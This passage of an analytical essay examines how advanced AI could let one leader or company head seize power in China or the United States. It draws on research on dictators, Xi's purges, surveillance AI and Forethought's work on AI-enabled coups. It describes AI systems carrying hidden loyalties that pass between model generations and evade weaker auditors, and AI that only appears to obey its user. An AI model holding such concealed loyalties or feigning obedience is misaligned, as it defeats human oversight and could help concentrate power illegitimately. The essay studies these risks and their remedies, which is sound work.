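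The obvious explanation for Beijing's refusal of American chips is that it doesn't want to depend on an American supplier. It has pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to domestic chips before releasing them, and it spends heavily to expand the domestic chip industry. If it feared what developers might build, it should be wary of Chinese chips as well. The refusal still delays developers, but the delay will end when Chinese chips become good enough, which could be just when the systems that run on them become dangerous.

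Meanwhile, the government wants AI to be widely used. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and similar products to exceed 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Shih described the official reaction to DeepSeek's success as very enthusiastic. The authorities encouraged the big technology companies to adopt its model, and Xi met its founder.

China spends far less than America on AI. Private investors put about $12 billion into Chinese AI in 2025 and about $286 billion into American AI. Adding a high estimate of Chinese public funding, $56 billion, still leaves China's total far below American private investment. Investors' nervousness and a shortage of chips probably explain more of the difference than caution does.

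Beijing has accepted slower AI for the sake of domestic chips, jobs and censorship. It is not publicly known to have stopped a training run because a model seemed likely to escape control, though perhaps no Chinese model has yet seemed that dangerous. Beijing's motives help predict when the party will use its power. It will probably act fast against an AI that spreads dissent, and more slowly against one that appears loyal and makes China stronger.

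### How colleagues restrain a dictator

The party's officials might stop a company, but someone also has to be able to stop the leader who commands them. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* gives the standard account of how that happens. Hardly any dictator controls enough soldiers, money and officials to govern alone, so he shares power with allies such as generals and senior party members. No court can enforce this agreement, so only the allies' threat to replace him deters him from taking their share.

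Regime insiders often remove authoritarian leaders. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power irregularly between 1946 and 2008, meaning that they didn't die naturally, lose an election or leave through some other constitutional process. Of the 303 whose manner of removal he could identify, insiders removed 205, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings brought down 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20 and foreign intervention removed 16.

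Svolik's totals show who usually removes a dictator when somebody does. They leave out leaders who died naturally in office, including some of the most powerful, so they don't establish that colleagues can usually stop a dictator. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that since the Cold War, coups have accounted for a smaller share of dictators' exits and popular protest for a larger one. Colleagues may therefore be a weaker restraint today than Svolik's totals suggest.

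The threat of removal can fail when a leader takes power in small steps. Suppose a minister's position is worth 10 points to him, and the leader takes some of his powers, leaving it worth 8. If he joins a coup and it succeeds, he gets back to 10. If it fails, he goes to prison, which is worth minus 20. He should join only if he thinks the coup has more than a 93 per cent chance of success, so he accepts the loss. After several more steps his position is worth 2, and a 74 per cent chance would be enough. But by then the leader controls the police, and a coup has at most a 40 per cent chance. In this invented example, people who act sensibly at each step can let a leader become unstoppable without intending to.

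Svolik distinguishes "contested" autocrats, whose allies can still threaten them, from "established" autocrats, who have escaped that threat. Historians describe a similar change in Mao Zedong, who listened to interests within the system before 1958 and overrode them afterwards. Colleagues rarely overthrow an established autocrat. Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein.

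Committees help a leader's allies by making his moves visible. If a politburo meets every month under fixed rules, its members will notice when he stops calling meetings or takes a decision that belonged to all of them, and they can respond before he has taken too much power. To apply the same check to an AGI, several senior people would have to know who can give the system instructions and what it has done. If only the leader's private office knew, his colleagues might discover his moves only after they had lost the means to object.

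This restraint is crude even when it works. An American senator who dislikes a surveillance programme can safely vote against it, while a Chinese minister may have to choose between accepting it and risking his freedom. Removing a dictator also usually changes less than people hope. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz studied 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

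### Party rule lasts, personal rule often ends badly

Geddes and her colleagues classify autocracies partly by how much the people around a dictator can limit him. In earlier work published in 1999, Geddes found that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personalist ones about 15 and single-party ones about 23. China's ruling party has held power for 77 years.

Party leaders who expect their regime to last have a reason to avoid gambles that might destroy it. But a durable regime also makes bad rule harder to end, which is what people who worry about lock-in fear most. Magaloni adds in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that regular multiparty elections can strengthen a ruling party against its own leader, even in a dictatorship. Ambitious members can threaten to leave and run against him, so he has to keep sharing the good posts. Discontented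 Chinese officials can't make that threat because they have no rival party to join.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that concentrating power in the leader made party-led regimes end sooner but military ones last longer. The death of a very dominant dictator was especially likely to cause a crisis. Their earlier study offers preliminary evidence that countries are less likely to become democracies after such a dictator's regime breaks down.

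Judging by the historical record, a more personalist Chinese regime would be easier to bring down but less likely to be replaced by a better one. But every dictator in that record needed human helpers, and an AGI might do much of those helpers' work.

Personalist rule seems more dangerous for other countries too. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of government started military disputes between 1946 and 1999. Civilian leaders who answered to a party elite started disputes about as rarely as democracies did. Personalist leaders and military juntas started them considerably more often.

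Weeks explains this by arguing that senior party officials have comfortable positions to lose in a war and can remove a leader who endangers them. A personalist ruler, she argues, can blame a defeat on somebody else and stay in power. His advisers are also more likely to tell him that he'll win. Her later book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), found that such rulers lost more of their wars.

Her "disputes" include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, and the pattern has exceptions. China, for example, invaded Vietnam in February 1979, when its leaders were supposed to be returning to collective rule after Mao. Still, the result undermines any simple ranking of democracies above all autocracies, because a single-party state whose party members can restrain their leader may pose about the same danger of war as a democracy. Whether this applies to China depends on whether party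 members there can still restrain their leader.

### From collective leadership to Xi

When Svolik published his book in November 2012, he could still cite China as a country with regular, institutionalised leadership changes. Jiang Zemin had handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao ten years earlier, and Hu handed it to Xi the month the book came out, roughly on schedule.

The main restraint in those years was the Politburo Standing Committee, an inner group that now has seven members. Shih told Patel that its members nominally held the same rank, so they could argue, and that they sometimes overruled the general secretary. A member who wanted personal control of a new weapon would have needed the agreement of several men with their own supporters.

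Xi has moved most decisions into smaller policy groups, and he chairs many of them. With perhaps one exception, everyone else in the room is his junior. According to Shih, no one in these groups would debate a policy with him, and his remarks at the end of a meeting become policy. Politburo members used to have some freedom in their own fields, but now they risk a purge if Xi sees them stalling.

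The National People's Congress could have refused to end the presidential term limit, but in March 2018 it approved the change by 2,958 votes to two, which showed how little public resistance was left. On paper the presidency matters less than the leadership of the party and the army, which never had a formal term limit. But with the presidential limit in place, ambitious officials could predict when the next vacancy would come. Now an official who wants to rise can't simply wait for Xi to leave and has to please him.

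Scholars disagree about how much of the restraint on China's leader Xi removed. In 2018 Susan Shirk, a political scientist and former American diplomat, described his rule as a return to the personalist rule that Deng Xiaoping had tried to prevent. Joseph Torigian doubts that the rules against it were ever that strong. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), he argued that personal prestige, damaging secrets and control of the soldiers and police decided the power struggles after Mao, and that formal votes counted for little. Party elders forced out two general secretaries in the 1980s, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, and several of those elders had no seat on the Standing Committee.

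If Torigian is right, Xi broke fewer restraints than Shirk believes, because fewer existed. That isn't reassuring about AGI, since it would mean that replacing Xi with a milder leader wouldn't restore a working system of checks, because the old one depended largely on a generation of revolutionaries who knew each other and are now dead.

### The purges up to November 2026

The clearest recent evidence comes from the armed forces. The Central Military Commission, which commands them, had seven members after the 2022 reshuffle. Xi has since purged five, including Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, whom many observers had considered a close ally of his. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin are left, and Zhang Shengmin has spent his career enforcing discipline, not commanding troops, according to The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions,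 absences*.

*Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that China had removed two top generals over alleged disloyalty and corruption. On 29 October, at its annual meeting, the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of a record 33 senior officials. Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*, which relays a BBC report, says that 16 of them came from the military. It also says that attendance at recent meetings fell from 364 in July 2024 to 315 in October 2025 and 279 in October 2026. The party has expelled 51 members during Xi's third term, compared with five in his second and 35 in his first.

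The purge extends beyond soldiers. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* lists a former head of the ministry for industry and information technology among those expelled, along with former chairmen of the state nuclear, missile and shipbuilding companies. A Chinese leader would need people like these to explain a dangerous technology to him. Their successors may be just as competent, but after seeing the expulsions they may be more afraid to speak frankly.

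The party presents all this as its answer to unchecked power. The communiqué that Xinhua published after the October meeting lists the people's oversight of government and the party's "self-reform" as two ways for a ruling party to escape decay. It claims that the campaign has removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military".

Some of that discipline could help in a takeoff. The party's inspectors punished 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026, according to Antena 3. A provincial boss or company founder who wanted to use an AI to build a private power base would have good reason to expect them to investigate. American company heads have much less to fear from their government, and Amodei himself lists AI companies among the actors that might seize power.

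But the inspectors ultimately work for Xi, and they don't investigate him. The discipline that makes everyone below him obey also makes it easier for him to use an AGI as he likes. Democratic checks, when they work, restrain the leader too. Party discipline looks like a decent safeguard against a coup by a company or a minister, but a very poor one against a leader who wants to make his rule permanent.

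### How constrained is Xi?

The purges are hard to interpret, because a leader may remove people to show his strength or because he fears them. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute told The Straits Times that the campaign aims less to eliminate rivals than to build a disciplined system that will outlast its current leaders. Antena 3 reports that Chong Ja Ian of Carnegie China thinks the campaign is now meant to consolidate authority and will expand according to how safe Xi feels. Chen Pokong, a US-based commentator, argues that Xi's hold on the military is weakening, because some of the officials he has lost came from his own circle. The Tribune took Chen's view from The Epoch Times, a newspaper that Falun Gong followers founded and that is strongly hostile to the party, so his view deserves some caution.

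Svolik's distinction helps sort these readings but can't settle them. If Xi were still a contested autocrat, his colleagues should occasionally make him back down. They might save a protected general or force him to name a successor. Nobody outside has seen clear evidence of either. He has removed two military vice-chairmen and three sitting Politburo members in one term without visible revolt, which fits an established autocrat much better. The evidence is incomplete, since a failed plot or a private compromise would probably stay secret. The American commentators who at various times called Stalin's or Mao's colleagues powerless were also guessing from outside.

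Shih adds a reason to think Xi's colleagues couldn't act against him even if they wanted to. Many of today's Politburo members rose through separate bureaucracies and don't trust each other. He thinks Xi probably arranged this because friends might join forces against him. Plotters would have to reveal themselves to one another, and any of them could win favour by reporting the rest.

Xi still faces practical limits. He needs officials to carry out his orders, he listens to experts, and he can't read everything himself. In late 2022 China dropped its strict COVID restrictions within weeks of street protests against them, although the virus was already spreading too fast to contain. Shih also considers Xi cautious about war. He argues that Xi would already have tried to take Taiwan if he wanted it badly enough to accept a very high risk, and that Russia's failure to conquer Ukraine quickly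 has probably made Xi more careful.

Such caution is valuable, but it is Xi's own, and his successor might not share it. The institutions around Xi would matter most if he changed his mind or died during a takeoff. Shih thought in 2025 that the military-industrial managers in the Politburo might steady a succession, because they mainly want their subsidies to continue. He named Ma Xingrui, among others, as typical of that group, and the party expelled Ma in October.

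The purges were continuing in November. *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Zhang Shengmin, who has led them, now has a seat on the Politburo. Analysts widely expect Xi to keep his post at the party congress in the second half of 2027. He will have accepted some restraint if he fills the empty seats on the military commission with officers who have their own reputations and supporters. If he instead appoints people who owe him their careers, or leaves the seats empty, the commission will be unable to object to what he does with an AGI.

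## How AI could put one leader in control

Until now, even a leader whose colleagues no longer dared to object has needed soldiers, police and clerks to carry out his orders, and some of them might refuse.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out, and that he hadn't done it. Less than three hours after the announcement, 190 legislators voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said the Assembly had managed to vote partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

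Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a general who commanded an army near Beijing, refused to lead it against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. He spent five years in prison, and other officers led his troops in. A ruler would struggle more if ten thousand soldiers refused, because they are much harder to replace quickly than one general.

A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. Suppose each person who has to know about a planned coup has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The plan then has about a one in 23,000 chance of staying secret if 1,000 people have to know, and about a 90 per cent chance if only ten do.

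In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group seizes power illegitimately, relying on AI in place of human supporters. Fewer people would have to know about the coup or obey its leaders.

### Three ways to manage without supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They assume AI far more capable than any available when they wrote. It outperforms top human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and it can run robots that do a soldier's work. They describe three developments that would make a coup easier, any one of which might be enough.

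An AI system could be openly loyal to an office holder, putting his instructions above the law and everyone else's instructions. Davidson and his colleagues don't expect this to happen automatically, because many people will want government systems to obey the law. But a head of state can give respectable reasons for wanting obedience, since he often already commands the armed forces. In one of their scenarios, an army rushes to buy robots because a rival power looks threatening. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders, even though everyone involved may have meant well.

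An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army or the civil service while working for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Forethought thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent system unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might talk. That protection weakens as AI takes over AI research. A hidden loyalty could then pass from one generation of systems to the next, so an army that inspected only the finished product might be checking too late. Detection methods should improve too, but they may not help much if the auditors have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

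Exclusive access to the most advanced AI is dangerous even if the army uses no AI. Developers keep new models to themselves for months, and if AI research speeds up, insiders could get far better political, legal and military advice during that time than anyone outside. A chief executive might demand unrestricted use of the best system, and a president might demand the same on grounds of national security. Someone with that advantage would also find it easier to make other AI systems secretly loyal to them.

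This danger could arise before armies consist mostly of machines. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene. It is hard to say whether human soldiers would also stand aside for machines. Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mainly try to join whichever side they expect to win. If he is right, a small automated force could succeed by looking unbeatable, but a general who quickly went on television to say that the army opposed it might still stop it.

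A leader planning a coup with AI can't be sure that the AI is loyal to him. Forethought warns that someone might stage a coup with a system that only appears to obey, and then lose power to it. That risk might make a cautious leader hesitate, but a reckless one could go ahead anyway and lose control of the AI.

### The same plan in two political systems

Suppose a head of government decides to replace the human staff of his security services with AI that obeys only him. He can present the plan as a way to save money or catch spies. The table lists who might notice, refuse to take part, or remove him at each stage.

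| Stage | Democracy | Single-party state |
|---|---|---|
| He orders the system | **Notice:** the developer, purchasing officials, legislative committees. **Refuse:** the developer, or a legislature that withholds money. **Remove:** the legislature, or voters at the next election. | **Notice:** the developer, the ministry, perhaps senior colleagues. **Refuse:** senior colleagues, if he still needs their consent. **Remove:** the same colleagues. |
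| Machines replace the staff | **Notice:** dismissed staff, unions, reporters. **Refuse:** agency heads, and judges hearing the staff's lawsuits. **Remove:** the legislature or voters. | **Notice:** dismissed staff, rival agencies. **Refuse:** security chiefs and generals. **Remove:** senior colleagues, with help from those chiefs. |
| He gives an illegal order | **Notice:** the victims, reporters, any remaining staff. **Refuse:** remaining staff, and the army if people still run it. **Remove:** the legislature, if somebody will enforce its vote. | **Notice:** the victims, and the few people who can see the system's records. **Refuse:** the army, if people still run it. **Remove:** generals and party colleagues acting together. |
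| He won't give up power | **Notice:** everyone. **Refuse or remove:** the army, if people still run it. | **Notice:** everyone. **Refuse or remove:** the army, if people still run it. |

The democracy has many more people in the first two rows, and they can act without risking their lives. But each has weaknesses that were already visible in 2026. If a developer refuses the contract, the government can go to another, as the Pentagon did within hours of its break with Anthropic. A congressional committee may never learn whom the system obeys, because that detail could be classified. Removing an American president through impeachment takes two-thirds of the Senate and has never happened. Removing a leader is easier in parliamentary democracies, where a majority can usually dismiss a prime minister with a single vote.

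When people object matters more than how many object, because nearly all the democratic barriers depend on somebody enforcing a decision, and the plan gradually removes the people who would enforce it. The Korean legislators had to get into the parliament building to vote. If machines that obeyed only Yoon had surrounded it, the vote might never have happened, and the court would have had nobody to carry out its ruling in April.

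A personalist ruler has already got past most of these barriers. He has no opposition committee, independent court or free newspaper to worry about, and he chose the security chiefs himself. The main remaining risk to him is that those chiefs, or the people under them, will turn on him. Insiders carried out about two-thirds of the irregular removals of dictators that Svolik could classify, so replacing them with machines would protect him from the most common kind. In a single-party state whose senior members still share power, the leader would have to get past them first, and they'd have a strong personal reason to stop him.

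An elected president starts much further from sole control than a dictator does, so he is more likely to fail or give up. If he succeeded, he would also do more damage, because his country has more freedom to lose. A dictator who succeeded would change less in the short run. His subjects would mainly lose their hope of outlasting him, and even his death might not help them, because Forethought thinks AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's aims indefinitely.

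### When the leader runs a company

The head of an AI company may have the most capable system in the country before the president knows it exists, though he doesn't command an army. This early access makes company heads a more likely source of this danger wherever private firms lead AI development, as they do in both the United States and China. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the people most likely to create hidden loyalties.

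At present, a chief executive depends on his staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company was worth little without its employees. If AI had been doing most of the research, their threat would have mattered much less. The outcome would then have depended on whose instructions the AI systems followed, and a board that meets a few times a year might not have known whose those were.

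Employees could equally have used that power against Altman, so automating their work matters politically. If he asked an engineer to hide something in a model, the engineer could refuse, warn colleagues or go to a reporter. An AI system that did the engineer's job and followed all his lawful instructions might comply, because the law may not yet forbid it. Forethought describes such a company, where some engineers want to add ethical limits and the managers persuade everyone that the limits would hurt productivity.

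Rival companies, customers and the government can limit a company head's power, though American agencies would probably act more slowly than China's party inspectors.

Nationalising the developers wouldn't remove the danger, because somebody would have to run the national project. In a fictional scenario from Forethought, a scientist with very broad authority runs an American project in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, and no outside organisation has systems good enough to discover what he has done. Eventually the military's machines obey him instead of the president. The scenario illustrates why Forethought recommends that governments avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

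### What facial recognition has done for China's police

No one has staged an AI-enabled coup, so the evidence has to come from less extreme uses of AI for political control. The most careful study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines whether unrest in China leads officials to buy facial recognition for local police, and whether those purchases help curb it. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of action between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million Chinese government purchasing contracts.

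Officials buy more facial-recognition AI after unrest. When a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology the next quarter. Most of the increase came after the unrest, so it wasn't simply part of an existing trend.

Finding out whether AI reduces unrest is harder, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most AI. Beraja and his colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which police can't control. When there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help predict whether it will also occur in a given place. They compared how much extra unrest the same conditions brought in prefectures with different amounts of police AI. One standard deviation more police AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter,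 or by about half where police had also bought cameras. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

The finding about staff is the most relevant to coups. A year after police departments bought the technology, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. AI was already doing some of the work of officers on patrol.

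The study's main result is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in two of its four versions and narrowly misses that level in the other two. The researchers inferred political motives from the timing of purchases, and they relied on news reports from a country that censors news, though they found similar numbers in other sources. They explicitly don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their data also predate today's AI systems. Facial recognition can pick a protester out of a crowd, but someone still has to make the arrest. The study therefore shows that a government can control the public with fewer people, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a leader could do without the loyalty of the officers who remain.

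Repression also helped the industry. Companies that won police contracts after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same researchers, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import China's surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. Their institutions tended to weaken in the same period, but the study doesn't establish that the imports caused this.

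### How many barriers has the United States already lost?

An elected leader can remove limits on his own power step by step, often through formally legal acts. Political scientists call this executive aggrandisement. It matters for AI because it can remove the barriers in the table's first two rows before the leader has bought any machines.

The best-known measurements come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks experts on each country to score its institutions. V-Dem's steering committee reports that the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 on the project's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. The uncertainty range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, so even the top figure implies a large fall. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly country scores since 1789 show a bigger one-year drop. The United States now ranks 51st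 of 179 countries.

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, measure the components of the fall separately. The score for legislative limits on the president dropped from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest in more than a century, while the score for judicial limits dropped only from 0.90 to 0.84. They calculate that comparable damage took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan about ten in Turkey.

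They also report that Trump dismissed independent inspectors general at 17 or more agencies and removed senior officials who weren't personally loyal to him from the Defense and Justice Departments and the FBI. These are the people who would be best placed to notice a plan to make the security services obey one man. The removals happened without advanced AI, but they would make the first stage of such a plan easier.

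The White House rejects the ratings. A spokeswoman called V-Dem "irrelevant" and "blatantly biased", according to KUOW's *Trump is dismantling democracy at unprecedented speed, global report finds*. Andrew Little and Anne Meng made a more serious criticism in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy when they used objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic and therefore scored countries lower. V-Dem usually has at least five experts score each item separately, which reduces the effect of one expert's bias but not of a bias they all share, such as pessimism from reading the same alarming articles.

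Defenders of the ratings reply that the answer depends on how democracy is defined. That seems fair, because a president can weaken Congress and the inspectors for years without rigging an election, and Little and Meng's indicators would hardly change. The dismissals are also public facts that don't depend on experts' moods. So the direction of the American change is fairly clear, though small differences in the ratings aren't worth arguing about.

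The ratings are as of 31 December 2025, and V-Dem rescores elections only in election years, so November's midterms aren't included. The legislative score, which fell the most, could recover fastest once the opposition takes control of both houses of Congress in January. South Korea's rating improved significantly in the year it removed Yoon. China was already among the lowest-scoring countries, so it has few barriers of this kind left to lose.

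### Would superintelligence end liberal democracy by default?

Some people make the stronger claim that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if nobody planned a coup. Governments have had to respect their citizens because they needed them as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines can fill all of those roles, citizens keep their rights only as long as whoever controls the machines chooses to respect them.

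Dean Ball made a careful version of this argument in the 2026 essay that launched the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. Borrowing Madison's phrase "parchment barriers", he argues that people could lose their power even if "the routine of voting for our representatives is maintained". He considers this kind of risk AI's largest in the long run. He also thinks replacing one president with another wouldn't fix it, because the problem goes deeper than current party politics.

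Ball wants a balance in which no person or small group can dominate the others and no malicious individual can easily harm millions, so he doesn't conclude that everyone should have the most powerful AI. He would like every high-stakes action by an AI to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, while people stay free to use AI anonymously for many other purposes. He admits that these principles conflict, and the essay proposes a research programme more than a set of laws. Ball says the views are his own, but he works for one of the companies whose power would have to be limited.

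The argument is persuasive about what could happen, but "by default" goes too far. Legislators have to pay for an army's machines, and someone has to decide whom the machines obey, while human soldiers and voters still have their old power. A country that settled the question of obedience before deploying them could keep much of its democracy. But the settlement would have to hold more or less forever, because a leader who broke it once might be able to prevent anyone from restoring it.

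The same reasoning applies to the Chinese Communist Party. It has about 100 million members, and a general secretary who didn't need officials wouldn't need most of those members. If superintelligence ends rule by the people, it will probably end rule by a party too, leaving power with whoever gives the AI its orders.

### Machines that refuse

The most direct remedy is to require AI to disobey illegal orders, as human soldiers must. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). To prevent "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for the person they serve, they want developers to design AI agents that refuse, especially when the agents work for a government. South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. An AI that followed that law would have stopped obeying Yoon's decree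 after the vote, even if he ordered it to continue.

Most cases would be harder. Forethought asks what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what is legal, or when it doesn't know enough to judge. A leader who controls the legislature can also change the law first. Anyone who can retrain the system can remove its duty to refuse, so a rule about who may retrain it matters as much as the duty itself.

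Governments may not want machines that can refuse orders. Today's military systems follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping their use legal. The Pentagon already fears that Claude might refuse tasks, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. If Congress wrote the limits, a machine's refusal would at least rest on a statute rather than a company's terms.

Another remedy, recommended by Forethought, is to give several independent groups access to the best systems, so that no one has them exclusively. In the United States, those groups could include congressional committees, the courts and both main parties. A committee with AI as good as the president's could examine a military system for hidden loyalties or work out what a complicated order would do. However, keeping more copies in more places would give thieves and spies more chances to steal them.

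Sharing control can also mean that several people must approve an order before the machines act on it. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs all had to agree, none of them could seize power alone, but they could still do it together and divide the country among themselves. Adding members of the opposition would make that much less likely, though it would also slow the response to an attack.

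Buying military AI from several suppliers mainly protects against a coup by the head of a supplier. If one firm's systems had a hidden loyalty, the other firms' systems might still be able to stop them. Having several suppliers does little to prevent a coup by a president, who would command all of their systems. Forethought therefore adds a separate rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

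The boldest idea is called "Kemalist AI", after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic, whose army long saw itself as the guardian of his constitution. Developers would build AI soldiers that value democracy for its own sake and refuse to obey anyone who tries to end it. They would protect democracy as human soldiers who believe in elections do today. This safeguard would be harder to get around than obedience to the law, because a leader who changed the law would still face an army that refused to help him end democracy.

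But machines would then have the final say over people's government, and nobody yet knows how to check an AI's values well enough to justify that. Turkey's army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 in the name of protecting the republic, and after the 1960 coup the new rulers hanged the prime minister. An AI army with a slightly wrong idea of democracy could do the same, and it would never be replaced through retirement as generals are. Law-following AI looks like the better choice for early takeoff, since courts and legislators could correct its mistakes while people still have enough power to enforce those corrections.

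### What a ruling party would adopt

Forethought designed its remedies for democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply more widely. A single-party state has the technical means to use nearly all of the remedies, but whether it would want to use a particular one depends on whom that remedy restrains.

Xi Jinping has good reasons to adopt the measures that protect a leader from everyone else. He would want auditors to search AI models for hidden loyalties, and security strict enough that no engineer or executive could tamper with a model. He would probably also want several competing suppliers, and China has enough capable developers to provide them. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) showed how Middle Eastern rulers built parallel forces to watch and balance their regular armies, and competing AI suppliers would serve the same purpose. These steps would make a coup by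 a general or a founder less likely, but they would not constrain Xi himself.

Law-following AI would have much the same effect in China. It could stop a provincial leader from using the police against his rivals. But China's constitution makes the party's leadership a defining feature of the political system and gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission overall responsibility for the commission's work. Xi is the chairman, so an AI that followed Chinese law perfectly would still obey him in most cases that matter here.

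Developers could also build a party version of Kemalist AI. China's army already owes its loyalty to the party rather than the state, so AI soldiers could be trained to serve the party as a body and disobey a leader who tried to replace it. This design is weak because someone has to tell the soldiers what the party wants. At present that person is Xi, and a system trained on the party's recent documents would be learning from text that repeatedly affirms his authority.

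Shared access would restrain Xi more. The seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee could each hold a veto over the most dangerous orders, and the party's discipline inspectors could have their own AI to examine the records. Xi is unlikely to propose this because it would give his colleagues back some of the power they have lost. Forethought argues that even powerful people should support such limits while they don't know who will end up in control of AI, but this gives little reason to a leader who expects to be that person. The argument would be much more persuasive just after Xi's death or retirement, when several senior officials might prefer a shared veto to the risk that one of the others would gain control of the AI.

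## How rapid change could destabilise either system

If Xi's colleagues agreed to share control of an AGI after his death, each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement a year later. That trust is hard to sustain when one of them is about to become much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. It can lead to a war between states, or to a coup inside a democracy or a single-party state, even if everyone involved would rather avoid one.

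### Why a shift in power can start a fight

Fighting destroys things, so two rivals who both know how a war would probably end should prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why sensible leaders fight anyway. Rivals may bluff about their strength, which makes it hard to agree on how a war would end. Or they may agree on that but have no way to hold each other to a deal.

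Invented numbers can illustrate the second reason. A and B are competing for something worth 100 points, and only next year's division of it counts. A has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, but by next year B will have AGI and A's chance will be 20 per cent. Each side loses 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. If A attacks now, it can expect 50 points minus 10, or 40. If A waits, B can expect 80 minus 10, or 70, from a war next year, so B will refuse any deal that gives it less than 70. A would get at most 30, so it attacks now.

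Both sides lose by fighting, because B also expects only 40 points from a war today and a deal that gave A 45 and B 55 would be better for both. B may offer that deal sincerely, but A knows that nobody can stop B from demanding 70 next year. A fights because its chance of winning will fall by 30 points, which is more than the 20 points the two sides would together lose by fighting. If A's chance were going to fall only to 35 per cent, it could hope for up to 45 points next year, so it would wait.

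Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that this rule covers several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately. In his version, war destroys a share of the prize. If that share is a fifth, the shift has to exceed 25 points, so A would still attack. B can try to buy A off with a large payment now, which works if A cares mostly about the present. Such a payment would work badly in a takeoff, because whoever comes out ahead might keep the prize permanently.

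A weakening side can attack even if neither side is greedy or mistaken. As Fearon points out, it attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and it may not expect its rival ever to attack.

### Rival states

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. But Fearon thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growing strength in 1914 made them more willing to risk a war and didn't cause it by itself, since they hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia.

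A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and could then ignore any treaty it had signed. Other countries might accept a rival's superintelligence in return for a share of the wealth, if they could be sure of getting it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr has the same worry about a rival that fears subjugation, and proposes mutual restraint and assurance.

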